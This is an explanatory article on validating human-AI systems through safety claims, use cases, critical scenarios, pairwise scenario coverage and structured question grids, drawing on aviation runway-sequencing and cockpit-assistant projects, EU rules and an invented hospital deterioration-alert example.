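# Validating human-AI systems with use cases and structured question grids

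## What is validated when people and AI work together

Many AI systems work by informing people's decisions. For example, an air traffic controller accepts or rejects a proposed landing order, and a nurse decides whether to act on a warning about a patient. Validating such a system means finding out whether the people and the AI together do the job safely and well in their real setting. One method starts with concrete descriptions of how the system is used, asks the people concerned a fixed set of questions, scores their answers, and compares those answers with what people actually do. Much of the detailed guidance comes from aviation, but the problem is just as visible in medicine.

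*A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare* (Felländer-Tsai, Loutfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an elderly patient fell and hurt the left shoulder. On the X-rays, an AI algorithm found a fracture at the top of the upper arm bone, with the pieces still in place. The radiologist examined the images, confirmed the fracture and wrote a report that did not mention a dislocation. The emergency physician, who admitted to having little experience with X-rays, trusted the report. An orthopaedic surgeon, who heard about the fracture but did not see the images, advised follow-up after two weeks. New X-rays then showed that the shoulder was dislocated, and a second look at the old ones showed that it had been dislocated from the start. By then the patient had a full-thickness tear of the rotator cuff and could barely move the arm at the shoulder.

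The fracture finding was apparently correct but incomplete, and the people who received it treated it as the whole answer. Felländer-Tsai and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency of a first finding to shape later judgements. That is an interpretation of a single case, and radiologists also miss dislocations without AI. Still, the patient's care depended on three clinicians as well as the algorithm, and a test of the algorithm's accuracy on fractures would have counted this case as a success.

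People can also err by rejecting correct AI suggestions. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, examiners did this and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the effect of AI on clinicians cannot be inferred from the accuracy of a model tested alone. It also concludes that experiments with radiologists do not establish how often such harm occurs in routine practice.

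### The basic terms

Validation therefore has to cover the combination of people, technology, procedures and organisation, usually called a *socio-technical system*, because these perform well or badly together. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, write of aviation that "safety is not an intrinsic property of an AI-based system". The same component can be safe in one control tower and dangerous in another, because its effect depends on the other equipment, the people and their procedures, and conditions such as weather and traffic. Their assessment therefore begins with a written description of all of these, including the designers' assumptions. For the injured shoulder, such a description would have to include the surgeon's consultation without images, which no specification of the algorithm would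 mention.

*Verification* means checking whether a system meets its specification. *Validation* means checking whether it does what its users, and the people it affects, need in its real setting. Suppose the specification of the shoulder algorithm required it to detect fractures with a stated accuracy. Finding this fracture would count towards passing verification. Validation would test whether patients with injured shoulders get the right diagnosis in a department that uses the algorithm, and in this case the patient did not. Such a failure may come from staff training, the screen layout, or the specification itself, if nobody thought to include dislocations.

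A *use case* describes who uses the system, for what purpose, in which setting and with what intended result. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) gives the example of the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a neural network under development in the European research project HAIKU. ISA proposes to tower controllers the order in which arriving and departing aircraft should use a single runway. The aim is to make better use of the runway and reduce the number of aircraft that have to break off a landing.

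A *scenario* is a specific course of events within a use case, detailed enough for people to discuss, simulate or test it. In one scenario for ISA, an arriving aircraft flies faster than expected, and the gap in which another aircraft was going to take off becomes too short. ISA therefore moves the arrival ahead of the departure and changes the numbers on the controller's display. An assessor can then ask specific questions, such as whether the controller notices the change and knows the reason for it. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) makes the same distinction between use cases and scenarios, and describes a procedure for collecting real use cases and expanding them into testable scenarios.

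*Critical scenarios*, in which ordinary variation or a failure could cause serious harm or loss of performance, deserve more attention than others. Stroeve and colleagues build them from extreme weather and system failures, but also from normal sensor errors, transmission delays, typical human reaction times and differences in how two people read the same display.

A *question grid* is a fixed table of questions, grouped by topic, with set answer options and room for evidence and follow-up. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes one. One row covers how far the team has engaged *stakeholders*, meaning anyone who builds, operates, manages or regulates the system or is affected by it. The lowest answer is that the team has engaged none of the relevant stakeholders. Higher answers are that it has engaged some and used some of their feedback, or that it has engaged most and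 used most of their useful feedback. An outsider can check these answers because each describes a specific state of affairs, whereas a bare "yes" would leave much room for generous interpretation.

The headings of a grid are usually *performance areas*, the aspects of the system that assessors judge. Stroeve and colleagues use ten: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, societal sustainability and environmental sustainability.

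All of this supports a *safety claim*, a statement that a named system is acceptably safe for a named use under named conditions. The claim must be specific enough that evidence could count against it, so "ISA is safe" does not qualify. An example that does is "Trained controllers using ISA can safely sequence traffic at this single-runway airport, up to this many movements an hour." Engineers call the structured argument and evidence for such a claim a safety case.

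### Levels of automation

The questions worth asking depend on how much the system does by itself. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out six levels in its March 2024 guidance. The table lists EASA's name for each level and how Stroeve and colleagues describe the division of work.

| Level | EASA's name | Who decides and who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The person takes all decisions and carries them out, sometimes with technical help |
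| 1B | Human cognitive assistance | The system supports the decision; the person decides and acts |
| 2A | Cooperation | The system proposes a solution; the person approves it or finds another; the system carries it out |
| 2B | Collaboration | The system selects and acts; the person supervises, and overrides or improves its choices |
| 3A | Advanced automation with a human safeguard | The system decides and acts within a set scope; the person steps in when it calls for help |
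| 3B | Advanced automation without supervision | The system decides and acts; there is no operator |

EASA distinguishes Level 1 from Level 2 by who implements decisions. At Level 1 the user implements them, while at Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions automatically, but the user keeps full oversight, can override it at any time and remains accountable. At Level 3 authority passes to the system.

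The line between 2A and 2B is harder to draw. In EASA's account, a cooperating system (2A) helps users reach their own goal and follows a division of tasks fixed in advance. A collaborating system (2B) shares a goal and an understanding of the situation with the user, and can renegotiate who does what as events unfold. Stroeve and colleagues instead describe 2B as supervision by a person who has only partial authority. An assessor will want to know how well the person and the system communicate if they are partners, and whether the person stays alert and can intervene in time if the person is a supervisor. The label 2B doesn't show which role the person has, so the description of the system has to state who does what.

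*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places ISA at 2A because it gives advice, but this label doesn't show that ISA implements the change anyway if the controller does nothing for a short time. The system treats silence as approval, so it cannot tell a distracted controller from a satisfied one. An older ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan had a separate step for systems that allow a limited time for veto before acting automatically, but the European scale does not.

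A low level also does not mean that the human side is safe. The shoulder algorithm would be at Level 1, since clinicians made every decision. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that operators may trust a system too much or too little. The same paper adds a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision. The 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed new issue that extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human is remote or absent.

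### Readiness levels

The maturity of a system limits what anyone can find out about it. NASA developed the nine-step *technology readiness level* (TRL) scale, which runs from basic principles to proven operation. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society later published a matching scale of *human readiness levels* (HRL), because many development programmes had neglected the fit between people and technology. Human readiness here means how ready the technology is for its intended users to use in its intended environment, not how ready the users are.

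| Level | Technology (TRL) | Use by people (HRL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Basic principles of human behaviour and performance |
| 2 | Concept or application | Human-centred concepts and guidelines |
| 3 | Proof of concept for critical functions | Requirements for human performance and interaction |
| 4 | Laboratory validation of components | Modelling and tests of parts of the task |
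| 5 | Validation of components in a relevant environment | Evaluation of prototypes in simulations of parts of the task |
| 6 | Demonstration of a prototype in a relevant environment | Demonstration of a mature design in a realistic simulation or the real setting |
| 7 | Demonstration of a prototype in operation | Full test in the operational environment with representative users |
| 8 | Qualification of the finished system | Test and approval of the finished system with representative users |
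| 9 | Proven success in operation | Successful use across the full range of operations, with monitoring |

The two levels can differ. A team may have a prototype that runs in a working control tower (TRL 7) but an interface that only its own engineers have used. The society's standard treats such a gap as a risk to the programme and advises developers to keep the two levels aligned. Formal approval comes mainly at level 8, but Stroeve and colleagues want the regulator involved much earlier, while changes are still cheap.

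Assessors need to interpret the same answer differently at different TRLs. A controller who says that the alerts are clear is predicting from a sketch at TRL 3 but reporting experience at TRL 9. Stroeve and colleagues tried their framework on ISA at TRL 5 to 6 because aviation had no AI system at a medium level of automation in live operation. They accept that their insights therefore remain qualitative.

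### Where the method comes from

The oldest strand is socio-technical design, which grew out of studies of British coal mines around 1950. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London saw that new machinery fell short of expectations when it broke up the working groups that had made the old methods succeed. Albert Cherns, Enid Mumford and Chris Clegg later turned the idea into design principles. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, revises a modern set of eight such principles for AI. Earlier work had checked that set against 306 problems from 13 cases in fields such as health care and manufacturing, only one of which involved AI. Herrmann's most useful idea for a question grid is that transparency is a task for the whole system, including its people. A grid should therefore ask whether a colleague can explain the AI's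 output, as well as whether the screen explains it.

Use cases come from software engineering. Ivar Jacobson introduced them in the 1980s as a way to state what a program must do by describing how someone would use it.

Human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, contributed the checklist and warnings about automation. In the 1950s Paul Fitts listed which tasks machines do better and which people do better. In "Ironies of Automation", published in the 1980s, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators, who need more training as a result because they must monitor for long stretches and take over at the worst moments. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* continues this tradition with 165 requirements in eight areas, which have already been applied to ISA and two cockpit assistants.

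The habit of asking what could go wrong before it does comes from hazard studies. The classic techniques are the fault tree, which traces an accident back to combinations of causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which works out what happens if each part fails. Engineers devised both for physical components that break, whereas the shoulder algorithm did not break. Stroeve and colleagues consider them poorly suited to software, AI and human behaviour, where harm can arise even when every part works as designed.

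The topics of many current grids go back to the guidelines for trustworthy AI that an expert group of the European Commission published in 2019. The group named seven requirements. People should keep control of an AI system, and the system should be reliable and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be open about how it works, treat different groups fairly, and benefit society and the environment. Somebody should also be answerable for its results. The group later produced a list of self-assessment questions. An annex to EASA's 2024 guidance adapts the full list to aviation under the same seven headings.

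### Three kinds of evidence

An assessor can learn about a socio-technical system from what people say about it, what they do with it in a scenario, and what happens in service. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, make a related distinction between what evaluators can infer from a model's outputs and what they have to observe in deployment. Their example is an AI that ranks job applicants, which influences recruiters through its scores and by determining which applications they see first. Measuring the model alone cannot reveal the second influence.

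What people say is available earliest and takes the fewest resources to collect. People can also describe things that documents leave out, such as informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure. Holmes and colleagues think direct contact with stakeholders is usually necessary to learn about these. But people cannot report what they do not notice. The radiologist in the shoulder case might well have said, sincerely, that the AI did not affect how carefully they read an image.

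Assessors can observe what people do in a *human-in-the-loop simulation*, a realistic simulation in which real operators work with the AI and influence what happens. The HAIKU project ran two with airline pilots and a cockpit assistant called FOCUS, which detects when a sudden event has startled a pilot and highlights the instrument that needs attention. After a simulated lightning strike, FOCUS helped startled pilots regain awareness and control quickly. Pilots' behaviour in a simulation is much better evidence than their opinions of a drawing, but it covers only the chosen scenarios, and pilots in a simulator may well be expecting trouble.

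Evidence from systems in service is the most relevant, but it arrives last and can be hard to interpret. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert system that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team. The automatic calls were associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more activations of the team. This is encouraging for the arrangement as a whole, but it does not show that the AI's predictions were good, since sending experienced staff to more bedsides might save lives even if the AI is mediocre at choosing which patients they visit. Holmes and colleagues list crediting the model with an outcome that came from the surrounding workflow as a recurring fault in AI evaluation.

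Assessors follow a fixed order. They state the safety claim, build scenarios from the use case, write the question grid and collect answers from stakeholders. They then score the answers, check them against observed behaviour, and finally judge how far the results support the claim.

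## Setting the safety claim and building the use cases

To turn "Is it safe?" into a safety claim, assessors have to specify what "it" is, who uses it, where, and how much harm would be too much. Consider an invented example: a hospital system that analyses patients' vital signs and warns a nurse when a patient seems to be getting worse. The claim could read:

*Version 2.3 of the alert system is acceptably safe for trained registered nurses to use on the adult surgical wards of this hospital, day and night, with at most eight patients per nurse and new vital signs at least every four hours. "Acceptably safe" means that doctors reach deteriorating patients at least as soon, on average, as they do today, and that when the system misses a patient, nurses notice by the next scheduled check in at least nine cases out of ten.*

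The version number matters because a supplier who retrains the model, or lowers the threshold for a warning, has made a different system, and the evidence about version 2.3 may not hold for it. Stroeve and colleagues' framework excludes generative AI and systems that keep adapting. The word "trained" excludes a temporary nurse on a first night shift. If the wards exceed the limit of eight patients on a third of nights, the claim doesn't cover those nights. An assessor can use the staff rota to check how often this happens before collecting other evidence.

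Conditions in a claim often begin as assumptions. Where the design documents leave something open, Stroeve and colleagues let assessors write down an assumption and continue. If the results are acceptable, the assumption can become a requirement. For example, an assessment that assumed a certain range of aircraft speeds supports operations only within that range, and the failure rate assumed for a communication link becomes the highest rate the design may have. The four-hour interval in the hospital would work the same way, so the claim would apply only if the hospital keeps to it.

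### Absolute and relative criteria

An *acceptance criterion* is the result, fixed in advance, that counts as good enough. An absolute criterion sets the required performance on a fixed scale. A relative criterion requires a certain improvement over a reference, usually the existing system, or allows no more than a certain loss. In the hospital claim, the criterion for the doctors' arrival time is relative to current practice, and the requirement of nine cases out of ten is absolute.

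The risk matrix is a well-known absolute criterion. It is a table with the severity of an outcome along one side and its likelihood along the other, and each cell is rated acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. A warning that comes five minutes late might be tolerable every week, while a preventable death might be unacceptable even once in ten years. But nobody knows how often a new system will contribute to a death, so assessors have to estimate the likelihood, and changing the estimate by one level can change the rating.

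Relative criteria partly avoid this problem. Stroeve and colleagues chose them for the runway assistant ISA, which they compared with current operations. But a comparison needs a measured baseline, and a hospital may not know how long deteriorating patients wait today. If they already wait too long, matching current practice is not good enough. An average can also improve while some patients do worse, such as those whose illness shows up late in their vital signs.

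Small permitted losses also add up. If each new version may cause 5% more delay than the one before, five versions in a row can add 28%. Comparing every version with the original baseline or setting an absolute limit prevents this. A sensible approach is to use a relative criterion for ordinary performance and an absolute limit for any harm that gains elsewhere should not excuse.

Some criteria instead concern the process, such as whether the designers followed a required quality assurance procedure. These are easy to check but provide the least information about what happens to patients. The assessors and stakeholders should agree on all criteria before they see any results, because they can nearly always find a threshold that a finished system passes.

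### What the law and aviation guidance require

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that certain EU laws already regulate, or a safety component of one, or because the act lists its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as examples safety components in transport, AI in robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications. Stroeve and colleagues summarise the duties as risk management, data governance, documentation and record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

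As of December 2026, these high-risk duties do not yet apply. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the EU Council's final approval in late June. According to the October 2026 version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for uses on the list will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to hiring software. The later one would probably apply to the hospital alert, if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

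The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The act presumes that a system complies if it conforms to the official European standards, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the first standard appeared only in October 2026 and covers quality management in organisations that provide AI. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave Brussels more time. Although Raposo is criticising overregulation, the argument also gives anyone writing a safety claim now a reason to plan for the duties in roughly their present form.

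The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aviation indirectly. The Act amended existing aviation laws to take those requirements into account, leaving the details to aviation rules. EASA's 2024 guidance lists objectives for AI systems but is only a step towards a formal certification scheme. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA is moving towards requirements specific to each aviation domain.

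A general objective has to be made specific before anyone can test it, and it can lose some of its meaning in the process. EASA wants an AI system to tolerate its users' errors. The ISA team turned this into a requirement that ISA adjust to controllers' manual inputs and keep recommending a sequence. This is easier to test, but a system could meet it by continuing to give advice after a controller's mistake without addressing the mistake. EASA also wants designers to define when explanations become available, given how urgent the situation is. For ISA this became "with minimum delay", which still needs a number of seconds. Neither the law nor the guidance gives such numbers, so the people making the claim have to choose and justify them.

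### The seven-step cycle

Stroeve and colleagues organise an assessment as a cycle. Before it starts, the assessors determine the level of automation, the readiness levels, the performance areas and the relevant official objectives. They keep a list of the objectives they set aside, because some may become relevant later. They then take seven steps:

1. Agree on the objectives, scope and criteria.
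2. Describe the socio-technical system.
3. Identify the conditions that can vary.
4. Construct critical scenarios.
5. Assess each performance area in those scenarios.
6. Evaluate the results together against the criteria.
7. If the results are too uncertain, improve the data or methods and return to step 5.

Step 6 can end in three ways. If performance is unacceptable, the designers change the system and the cycle starts again at the same readiness level. If it is acceptable, the assumptions and results become requirements for the next, more mature version. If it is unclear whether performance is acceptable, the assessors look for better evidence, or the designers change the system when the uncertainty affects many scenarios.

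Early in the system's development, the cycle has a broad scope, and the assessors may leave out performance areas that the design doesn't yet cover in enough detail. Later, they can study a narrow topic closely, such as how people and the AI interact in a few selected scenarios. Step 5 usually takes the most work, but the assessors can only find problems there that steps 2 to 4 have made visible.

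### Describing the use case

The simplest of three recent templates comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University. The worksheet in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* has six elements: use case, sector, users, intended outcomes, expected impacts, and measures of performance. It separates direct users, such as a loan officer, from indirect users, such as loan applicants. The expected impacts can include both benefits and harms.

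The researchers tried the worksheet in health care, content moderation and intelligence analysis, and then used it with 17 experts from US financial services. They sent the experts the worksheet in advance, then met them online for about an hour in groups of two to four from the same organisation. The meetings produced six use cases: cyber defence, software development, gathering evidence of financial crime, filing reports of suspicious activity, writing credit memos, and supporting call-centre staff.

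The experts were asked for their organisations' "top" use cases without a definition of "top", and they took it to mean those with the most potential, often for productivity. All the answers concerned internal work. Several experts described their industry as risk-averse and said it "can't get it wrong" with customers, so the uses that worried them most may be missing. An assessor looking for dangers should ask about them directly, for instance by asking which use would do the most damage if the AI were wrong.

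*Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2023) are more formal. Each card combines a table with a diagram of who interacts with which function, based on a standard software engineering notation. The table has fields for the steps of normal use, what happens when a step fails, and foreseeable misuse. Three further fields help determine the legal risk level: the type of product, the area of application, and whether the AI is a safety component. The team wrote the cards for the 2021 draft of the AI Act, so users today have to check these fields against the final text.

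One of the five sample cards describes a phone app that tells blind and partially sighted people what is around them. It can name friends whose faces the user has registered. Filling in the card showed that this function puts the app in a high-risk category, biometric identification, and that the provider could avoid the category by removing the function. The card's answer to the question about a safety component is "no", because the app assists its user and has no safety function. That answer is debatable, because the draft act also counted components whose failure endangers people, and a user who relies on the app to find the exit could be hurt if it doesn't mention a step on the way.

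Hupont and colleagues showed three of the cards to 11 experts, all with some knowledge of the act. On a five-point scale, the experts rated the cards 4.1 on average for how easy they were to understand and 3.8 for how well they supported a judgement of the risk level. Five of the 11 thought an important field was missing. The experts gave opinions only on finished cards, and a harder test would be to have several people fill in a card for the same system and see whether they reach the same risk level.

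*Context specification*, the method of Holmes and colleagues, starts from the concerns of the people involved. A manager might ask, for example, whether employees are relying on a tool too much and losing their skills. The assessors name the concern (over-reliance), define it, and look for observable signs of it. In Holmes and colleagues' example of the AI that ranks job applicants, a railway operator is hiring rail controllers. Assessors could observe how often and in which direction recruiters overrule the ranking, and whether they read the AI's summary before or after the application. The results go into a *context brief*, which also records the decisions people have to make, the pressures on them, and what remains unknown.

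The railway operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues say the method still needs trials in real deployments. The method also depends on process maps, policies and incident logs, which are often incomplete or out of date. Even so, the brief is the most useful of the three templates for setting acceptance criteria, because each concern already leads to something measurable. The worksheet is quicker to fill in, and the card is better for working out which legal duties apply. All three describe a use case, but none alone shows how the use could go wrong.

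### From varying conditions to critical scenarios

In step 3 of the cycle, assessors list everything that can disturb or change the work. They draw on existing hazard lists, safety studies, research on AI and human factors, and brainstorming. The list covers the AI, the other equipment, the people, and the interactions among them. For the hospital alert, it might include late vital signs, a nurse new to the ward, a shift handover, and a run of false alarms earlier in the night.

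Step 4 works backwards from an outcome that would matter for a performance area, such as two aircraft coming too close together or a dispute about liability. For the hospital alert, the outcome could be that a patient gets worse for two hours and nobody examines them. The assessors then work out how the conditions on their list could combine to produce it. For example, a nurse has silenced several false alarms, the vital signs arrive late, and the one correct warning appears during handover, when each of two nurses assumes the other is dealing with it. Nothing has broken down, and none of these conditions would have caused the harm alone.

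The number of possible scenarios grows quickly, so Stroeve and colleagues group similar conditions into clusters. Noise, distraction and a screen that faces the wrong way could all belong to the cluster "the nurse does not notice the warning", which can then appear in several scenarios. It also helps to write one version of a scenario in which the AI is right and another in which it is wrong, because the same decision can be a mistake in the first and good judgement in the second. Stroeve and colleagues do this for a controller who rejects ISA's advice.

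Some failures are hard to think of unaided. A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a method that originated in the chemical industry, makes the search for them more systematic. A team with varied expertise divides the work into steps and applies a fixed set of *guidewords* to each step. The table shows three guidewords applied to the hospital alert.

| Step | Not done | Other than | Too late |
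|---|---|---|---|
| The system warns the nurse | The patient gets worse but no warning appears | The warning names the patient in the next bed | The warning appears after the patient has collapsed |
| The nurse reads the warning | The nurse silences it along with a run of false alarms | The nurse takes it for a repeat of an earlier warning | The nurse is helping another patient and reads it 20 minutes later |
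| The nurse examines the patient | The nurse calls the doctor without looking at the patient | The nurse checks only the reading that set off the warning | The nurse finishes handing out medicines first |
| The doctor decides on treatment | The message never reaches the doctor | The doctor treats the cause that the system suggested, which is wrong | The doctor is in the operating theatre |

For each cell, the team discusses possible causes, the consequences, and what would prevent the failure or reveal it in time. If they consider a cell impossible, they write down why so that others can challenge the reason. Four of the twelve failures start with the AI: the three in the first row and the wrong cause that the system suggests to the doctor. The other eight involve the people and the communication between them, and testing the model alone would reveal none of them.

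The guidewords apply to one step at a time, so the team still has to combine the results into longer scenarios. They also identify departures from the intended procedure, which is a problem if the written procedure differs from what nurses do. The study should therefore start from an analysis of how the work is actually done and include people who do it. Stroeve and colleagues list HAZOP as usable from readiness level 3, when there is a concept but no working product.

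### Expanding use cases with a language model

A language model can turn a few use cases into many scenarios. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* describes how the NIST and Carnegie Mellon team did this in three stages with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Two team members checked all the scenarios by hand and adjusted the prompts where necessary.

In the first stage, the model proposed titles and one-sentence descriptions based on the use case and the impacts the experts had named. The reviewers checked that each was realistic and different from the others. This check matters most because the later stages would otherwise build on an unrealistic idea. In the second stage, the model added the users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and measures, using a NIST list of generative AI risks as a guide. In the third, it wrote a short story about the use of the system and an objective for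 red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

The team ended up with 107 scenarios, spread about evenly over the six use cases. This suggests that the number reflects how the team prompted the model more than how many ways each task can go wrong, since supporting call-centre staff and investigating financial crime are unlikely to need the same number. The risks came mainly from a single list, and the team found no comparable list of benefits to check against.

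The team also wrote a rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready for use. Its eight categories cover:

- the relevance and clarity of the use case
- the completeness of the story
- the quality of the objective
- the assumptions about attackers
- missing perspectives and other broader considerations
- the impacts
- the measures of success
- less visible risks, such as knock-on effects

The rubric is still a draft. The team has not formally tested it with experts or decided whether some categories should count for more than others. In the published table, the guiding questions for the quality of the objective repeat those for the clarity of the use case, so assessors will have to write their own for the objective. Anyone who isn't red teaming can drop the category on attackers, and should probably replace it with one on how the user might misread, ignore or overtrust the AI.

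The team expects that better models may make some intermediate checks unnecessary, but it still strongly recommends beginning and ending with human experts. That seems right even for much stronger models, because a model may lack information about a ward's informal habits if nobody has written them down.

### Covering combinations of conditions

A long list of scenarios can still leave out important combinations. Suppose the hospital's assessors choose five factors with three values each:

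- the AI's output: a correct warning, a false alarm or a missed deterioration
- the nurse: regular, newly qualified or temporary
- the time: mid-shift, handover or night
- the patient's data: complete, late or partly missing
- other alarms in the past hour: none, some or many

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations, too many to simulate with real nurses. Software testers often cover every *pair* of values instead, because one or two conditions are enough to trigger many faults. Five factors form ten pairs, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, which makes 90 pairs of values to cover. Each scenario covers ten of them, so at least nine scenarios are necessary. The following 11 cover all 90.

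| Scenario | AI's output | Nurse | Time | Patient's data | Other alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Regular | Mid-shift | Complete | None |
| 2 | Correct | Newly qualified | Handover | Late | Many |
| 3 | Missed | Regular | Handover | Late | Some |
| 4 | False alarm | Temporary | Mid-shift | Late | Some |
| 5 | False alarm | Newly qualified | Night | Complete | Some |
| 6 | False alarm | Newly qualified | Handover | Partly missing | None |
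| 7 | Correct | Temporary | Night | Partly missing | Some |
| 8 | False alarm | Regular | Night | Partly missing | Many |
| 9 | Missed | Newly qualified | Mid-shift | Partly missing | Many |
| 10 | Missed | Temporary | Handover | Complete | Many |
| 11 | Missed | Temporary | Night | Late | None |

Readers can check this by choosing any two columns and looking for all nine pairs. For example, each kind of nurse sees each kind of AI output at least once. The AI is right in only three of the 11 scenarios, which helps find weaknesses but doesn't show how often nurses would face an error in practice.

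Pair coverage can miss problems that occur only when three conditions combine. A newly qualified nurse might cope with a night shift or with many alarms, but not with both at once. The table includes each pair of these conditions, but no scenario has all three. The 11 scenarios cover 110 of the 270 possible combinations of three values. If the assessors have reason to worry about a particular combination, they should add it.

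The method also doesn't account for the order of events. False alarms at midnight may cause a nurse to dismiss a correct warning at 3 a.m., and separate scenarios won't show this. The method gives a rare, deadly pair the same weight as a common, harmless one, and it cannot include a factor that nobody thought of. Running each scenario once also cannot establish how often people fail.

### Common faults in a set of scenarios

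The most common fault is probably to include only normal operation. One sign is that every scenario ends as the designers intended, with working equipment and enough time. Another is that the assessors' list of varying conditions contains items, such as a handover or late data, that appear in none of the scenarios.

Leaving out scenarios in which the AI is wrong is just as serious. If the correct response is always to accept the AI's advice, a nurse who accepts everything without thinking will get a perfect score. An interface that discourages people from questioning the advice would also score well. A quick check is to write the correct human response next to each scenario and count how many require the person to disagree with the AI or to act when the AI has given no warning.

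Developers tend to choose scenarios that follow the feature list or the sales demonstration, with attentive users who understand the system as well as its designers do. A record of who proposed each scenario makes this easy to see. *Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, by Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, offers a practical remedy for care services in the form of 11 cards. Each card describes a typical problem, such as predictions that arrive at the wrong point in a decision, disrupted routines, or extra work for staff, and includes an example and questions for discussion.

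Reinmund and colleagues tried the cards in workshops at two British organisations, with 26 people who included managers, data scientists and frontline care staff. The cards helped people from different professions discuss how the tool and the organisation affected each other. Participants found the accompanying ready-made solutions too prescriptive, and the researchers then left more room for people's own ideas. An assessor can use the problem cards without the solutions and ask frontline staff to turn each relevant problem into a scenario from their own work.

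Language models add a newer fault, near-duplicate scenarios, which have different titles, names and wards but the same sequence of events. Assessors can spot them by checking whether swapping the names would turn one scenario into another. They can measure the problem by recording the value of each factor in every scenario and counting the distinct pairs of values covered. If a model writes 100 stories about the hospital alert in which the nurse is always a regular and the data are always complete, the stories can cover at most 46 of the 90 pairs, far fewer than the 11 scenarios in the table cover.

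## Writing the question grid

Many of the questions come from the critical scenarios. For example, if a nurse might silence a correct warning along with a run of false alarms, someone has to ask how nurses tell the two apart and decide what answer would be good enough.

### The parts of a row

A complete row of the grid has seven parts. The example below is for the hospital alert, with invented results.

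| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Nurses know why the system has warned them |
| Question | In simulated night shifts, what share of nurses can name the reading that set off a warning within 15 seconds of opening it? |
| Answer options | Met (at least 90%), partly met (50% to 89%), not met (under 50%), not applicable, not yet answerable |
| Evidence | Recordings of 20 nurses using version 2.3, of whom 13 named the right reading in time |
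| Verdict | Partly met (65%), which is not good enough for a trial on a ward |
| Action | Move the reading, and the time a nurse took it, to the top of the warning, then repeat the test with other nurses |
| Owner | The head of interface design, before the ward trial |

The requirement states what has to be true, and the question is a way to find out whether it is. Because the two are separate, assessors can replace a poor question without lowering the requirement. The people who build or use the system usually answer the question, and the assessor decides the verdict. With only 20 nurses, the true share is plausibly between about 43% and 82%, but that whole range is below 90%, so the small sample doesn't cast doubt on this verdict.

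Published grids often leave out some of these parts. Barry Kirwan's aviation question set, in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, has three columns: the question, a short answer and a justification. HAIQU, a web app that grew out of it, adds possible design changes. Neither has a column for an owner in its published extracts, so a team can agree on an improvement without assigning anyone to make it.

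The evidence column should point to something another person can inspect. For questions about accountability, Stroeve and colleagues suggest organisation charts, notes of workshops with users, competency descriptions, risk assessments and schedules of simulation tests. Measurements need more care. SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide from a European aviation project, lists six properties to look for in a measure. Three of them are sensitivity (it changes when the thing of interest changes), selectivity (it stays the same when only other things change) and diagnosticity (it helps to identify the cause). Nurses' ratings of their own workload might be sensitive, but they would also rise on a ward that is short of staff. SafeTeam recommends combining measures, since no single one is likely to have every property.

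### Making a vague question answerable

The row above could have started as "Is the AI transparent?", but people in different roles would interpret that question differently. A developer could honestly say yes because the documentation is thorough, a manager because the supplier gave a clear presentation, and a nurse because the screen shows a reason for each warning.

To rewrite the question, the assessors have to decide who needs to understand what, when, and how well. Here they decided that a nurse on a night shift should understand which reading set off the warning within the first 15 seconds. They also chose to observe nurses instead of asking them whether the explanation is clear, because a nurse who has misread the screen may still find it clear. The assessors also need to justify the numbers they choose. They could base the 15 seconds on observations of how long nurses on a busy ward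 look at a warning before they act.

The new question is narrower than the old one. A nurse might correctly name a low oxygen reading without knowing that the system often gives false alarms for patients with chronic lung disease. The grid needs a second row to cover that knowledge and a third to cover what the hospital tells patients about the system. Kirwan's set has 13 questions on explainability alone, including whether users can see data that the AI ignored and whether explanations use terms from the users' own work.

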